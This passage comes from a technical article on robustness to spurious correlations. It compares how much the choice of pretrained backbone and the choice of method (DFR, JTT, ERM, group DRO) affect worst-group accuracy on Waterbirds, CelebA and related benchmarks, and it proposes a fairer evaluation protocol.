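| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k, labels | 76.5% | 74.3% | 90.2% |
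| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21k, labels | 74.5% | 75.9% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k, DINO | 72.9% | 72.5% | 89.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k, SimCLR | 70.1% | 68.1% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k, Barlow Twins | 67.3% | 72.4% | 88.3% |
| ViT-B | SWAG, hashtags | 82.7% | 81.2% | 87.5% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, labels | 69.9% | 73.8% | 87.2% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k, DINO | 63.9% | 64.6% | 90.2% |
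| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k, labels | 51.2% | 52.6% | 80.4% |
| ViT-B | CLIP, 400 million pairs | 40.4% | 40.4% | 78.2% |
| ViT-B | CLIP, 2.3 billion pairs | 39.6% | 46.9% | 75.5% |

DFR ranks first on all 11 backbones, so its rank doesn't depend on using the standard ResNet-50. Its lead over ERM ranges from 5 points with SWAG pretraining to 38 with the smaller CLIP model. JTT beats ERM on six backbones, loses on four and ties on one. Most of these differences are small, and ERM's standard deviation across seeds was 4.7 points in the main comparison, so the order of ERM and JTT is uncertain on any single backbone.

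Yang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining dataset has by far the largest effect on worst-group accuracy, and that larger datasets work better. On Waterbirds, larger datasets help the transformers pretrained with labels or hashtags, but the ResNet-50 gains nothing from ImageNet-21k. The CLIP models do worst, although only the SWAG models were pretrained on more data. CLIP's low accuracy may be due to poor fine-tuning, since other work has obtained worst-group accuracies above 90% with CLIP on a version of Waterbirds.

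The order of the methods also holds on CheXpert, where DFR beats JTT on ten backbones and ties on one, and JTT always beats ERM. On NICO++, however, DFR scores below ERM on eight backbones, ties with it on two and beats it on one. In this comparison, changing the dataset affects DFR's rank more than changing the backbone does.

For text, Yang and colleagues tested five backbones on CivilComments. With group labels, DFR was best on all five. Without them, it was best on four but came last on BERT, the benchmark's default, where JTT led with 69.6%. In their main comparison, also without group labels, JTT scored only 51.0% on BERT, so the exception may come from an unusually good JTT result rather than from the backbone.

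### Comparing the spreads

The same appendix makes it possible to compare the effects of backbone and method within one protocol. Using the earlier notation, in which $A(b,m)$ is the worst-group accuracy of method $m$ on backbone $b$, each score splits into four parts:

$$A(b,m)=\mu+\alpha_b+\beta_m+\gamma_{b,m}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_b$ is how far backbone $b$'s average lies above or below it, and $\beta_m$ is the same for method $m$. The remainder, $\gamma_{b,m}$, is how much better or worse method $m$ does on backbone $b$ than the two averages predict. If the remainders are small compared with the differences between methods, a ranking from one backbone also holds on the others. The table shows how much of the total squared variation comes from each part.

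| Dataset | Backbone | Method | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| Waterbirds, without CLIP | 33% | 57% | 9% |
| CheXpert | 6% | 85% | 9% |
| NICO++ | 40% | 38% | 22% |

On Waterbirds, backbone and method matter about equally, and which one matters more depends on whether the two CLIP models are included. On CheXpert, method matters far more than backbone. The remaining variation includes noise between runs, which can't be separated out using these results. The comparison did not include CelebA.

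A broader set of methods has a smaller spread on Waterbirds than a set of backbones does.

| What varies on Waterbirds | Source | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, on one ResNet-50 | Bell and colleagues | 5.3 |
| 19 methods, on one ResNet-50 | Yang and colleagues | 6.2 |
| 11 backbones, with ERM | Yang and colleagues | 14.5 |
| 11 backbones, with DFR | Yang and colleagues | 5.4 |
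| 9 backbones, with ERM | Ghosal and colleagues | 16 |

The last row uses the nine scores given earlier from the 2022 comparison of transformers and BiT networks. Changing the backbone moves the score two to three times as much as changing the method if the backbones are compared with ERM, and about as much if they are compared with DFR.

These ratios are rough because protocols differ between papers and neither the backbones nor the methods were chosen to be representative. With ERM, leaving out the two CLIP models reduces the spread across the 11 backbones from 14.5 to 8.9 points. The spread across methods is no more stable. It is 11.0 points on Citybirds, twice that on Waterbirds, even though the two datasets have the same kind of task and the same group sizes.

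On CelebA, the spread across methods is 13.9 points. No comparable figure exists for backbones under SubpopBench's protocol, but in the sweep by Izmailov and colleagues, the best of 78 networks beat the ResNet-50 by only 7 points with ERM. The choice of backbone is therefore less likely to change how methods rank on CelebA, at least among ImageNet-pretrained networks.

### Current reporting practice

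*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* is one of the recent papers that use only an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and CelebA. It proposes a classifier that sorts training images into "easy" and "hard" branches according to whether the network classifies them correctly. The classifier scores 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. All the competing scores on these two datasets come from earlier papers. On two other datasets, some methods had no published scores, so the researchers ran those methods themselves with the same tuning budget as their own.

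Using a single backbone makes results easier to compare and saves computing time. SubpopBench needs 19 runs for each method and dataset, so 20 methods on 12 datasets take up to 4,560 runs for each of the three group-label settings. Repeating this for all 11 image backbones would take tens of thousands of runs.

A shared backbone doesn't make scores comparable if the tuning and model selection differ. With an ImageNet ResNet-50, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 78.6% in SubpopBench, 84.8% in the later runs by Bell and colleagues, and 90.7% in the scores that *Discovering Latent Groups* copies. The best method can also change. DFR leads on Waterbirds in SubpopBench with 91.0%, but Bell and colleagues used the same software and backbone and found LISA best with 87.0%.

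A more fundamental objection is that some methods may work only when the backbone is weak enough. JTT and the tree in *Discovering Latent Groups* both look for rare groups among a network's mistakes. Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of the images are in the common groups, and the network misclassifies a fraction $e_{\text{common}}$ of them and $e_{\text{rare}}$ of the others. The share of rare-group images among the mistakes is then

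$$\frac{e_{\text{rare}}(1-\rho)}{e_{\text{rare}}(1-\rho)+e_{\text{common}}\,\rho}$$

The paper considers a network that follows the background in 98% of cases. With $\rho=0.95$, it misclassifies 98% of the rare images and 2% of the common ones, and 72% of its mistakes come from rare groups. If a stronger backbone reduced the error rate on rare images to 11% without changing the rate on common ones, only 22% of the mistakes would come from rare groups. Many of the images the method targets would then have nothing to do with the spurious correlation. The paper acknowledges that its sorting fails when the rare groups are easy to learn. Good pretraining can make them easy to learn, but the paper doesn't test this with a second backbone on Waterbirds or CelebA.

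Trying other backbones takes little extra programming, because the software that Yang and colleagues released for SubpopBench already includes 11 image backbones and five text backbones.

### A comparison that separates method from backbone

A fairer comparison would run every method on several backbones, including the ImageNet ResNet-50 for continuity with older work. The others should differ from it in as few ways as possible. Adding a ResNet-50 pretrained on the same photographs without labels would test the effect of the pretraining method, and comparing two DINOv2 models of different sizes would come close to testing the effect of size alone. Reporting each method's gain over ERM on every backbone would show whether the gain is consistent.

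The comparison also needs frozen features and a common last layer. Let $e_0$ be the backbone's frozen features, $e_E$ its features after ERM fine-tuning and $e_m$ its features after training with method $m$, whose own last layer is $h_m$. With $W(e,h)$ again for worst-group accuracy and $h^*$ for the last layer that DFR fits to each set of features, a score splits into

$$A(b,m)=\underbrace{W(e_0,h^*)}_{\text{pretrained}}+\underbrace{W(e_E,h^*)-W(e_0,h^*)}_{\text{fine-tuning}}+\underbrace{W(e_m,h^*)-W(e_E,h^*)}_{\text{method's features}}+\underbrace{W(e_m,h_m)-W(e_m,h^*)}_{\text{method's last layer}}$$

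The results for group DRO with early stopping on a ResNet-50 are one example. The frozen CelebA score comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, and the other scores come from Izmailov and colleagues.

| Points of worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen pretrained features, DFR's last layer | 88.2 | 73.1 |
| Change from ERM fine-tuning | +2.9 | +16.3 |
| Change from group DRO's features | −1.2 | +1.7 |
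| Change from group DRO's own last layer | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| Group DRO's score | 90.7 | 90.6 |

The two final scores are almost the same, but fine-tuning contributes over five times as much on CelebA, which a table of final scores alone would not show. The split doesn't count fixing ERM's last layer as part of group DRO's contribution, so the comparison should also report ERM's score with its own last layer.

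Training from scratch belongs in the comparison only where the benchmark's own data are sufficient, as on CelebA but not on Waterbirds.

Each method should get the same number of tuning trials on each backbone, and the search should cover weight decay and stopping time. Methods should also have the same group labels and be allowed to use them for the same purposes. If DFR fits its last layer on group-labelled validation images, a competing method should be allowed to train on them too, or the results should appear in separate tables.

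Waterbirds also needs a check for overlap between its birds and the pretraining classes. The cleanest check would be to pretrain the same network twice, once with the bird categories and once with an equal number of other images in their place, and then rank the methods again with each network. This would take a lot of compute for ImageNet-21k but is feasible for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k.

Apart from that check, the compute required is moderate. Testing five methods on four backbones and two datasets, with SubpopBench's 19 runs per combination, takes 760 runs, and training the same methods from scratch on CelebA adds 95. Fitting new last layers takes little compute by comparison. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) already covered a larger grid, with seven pretrained networks, three kinds of data augmentation, five datasets and 1,330 trained models in total.
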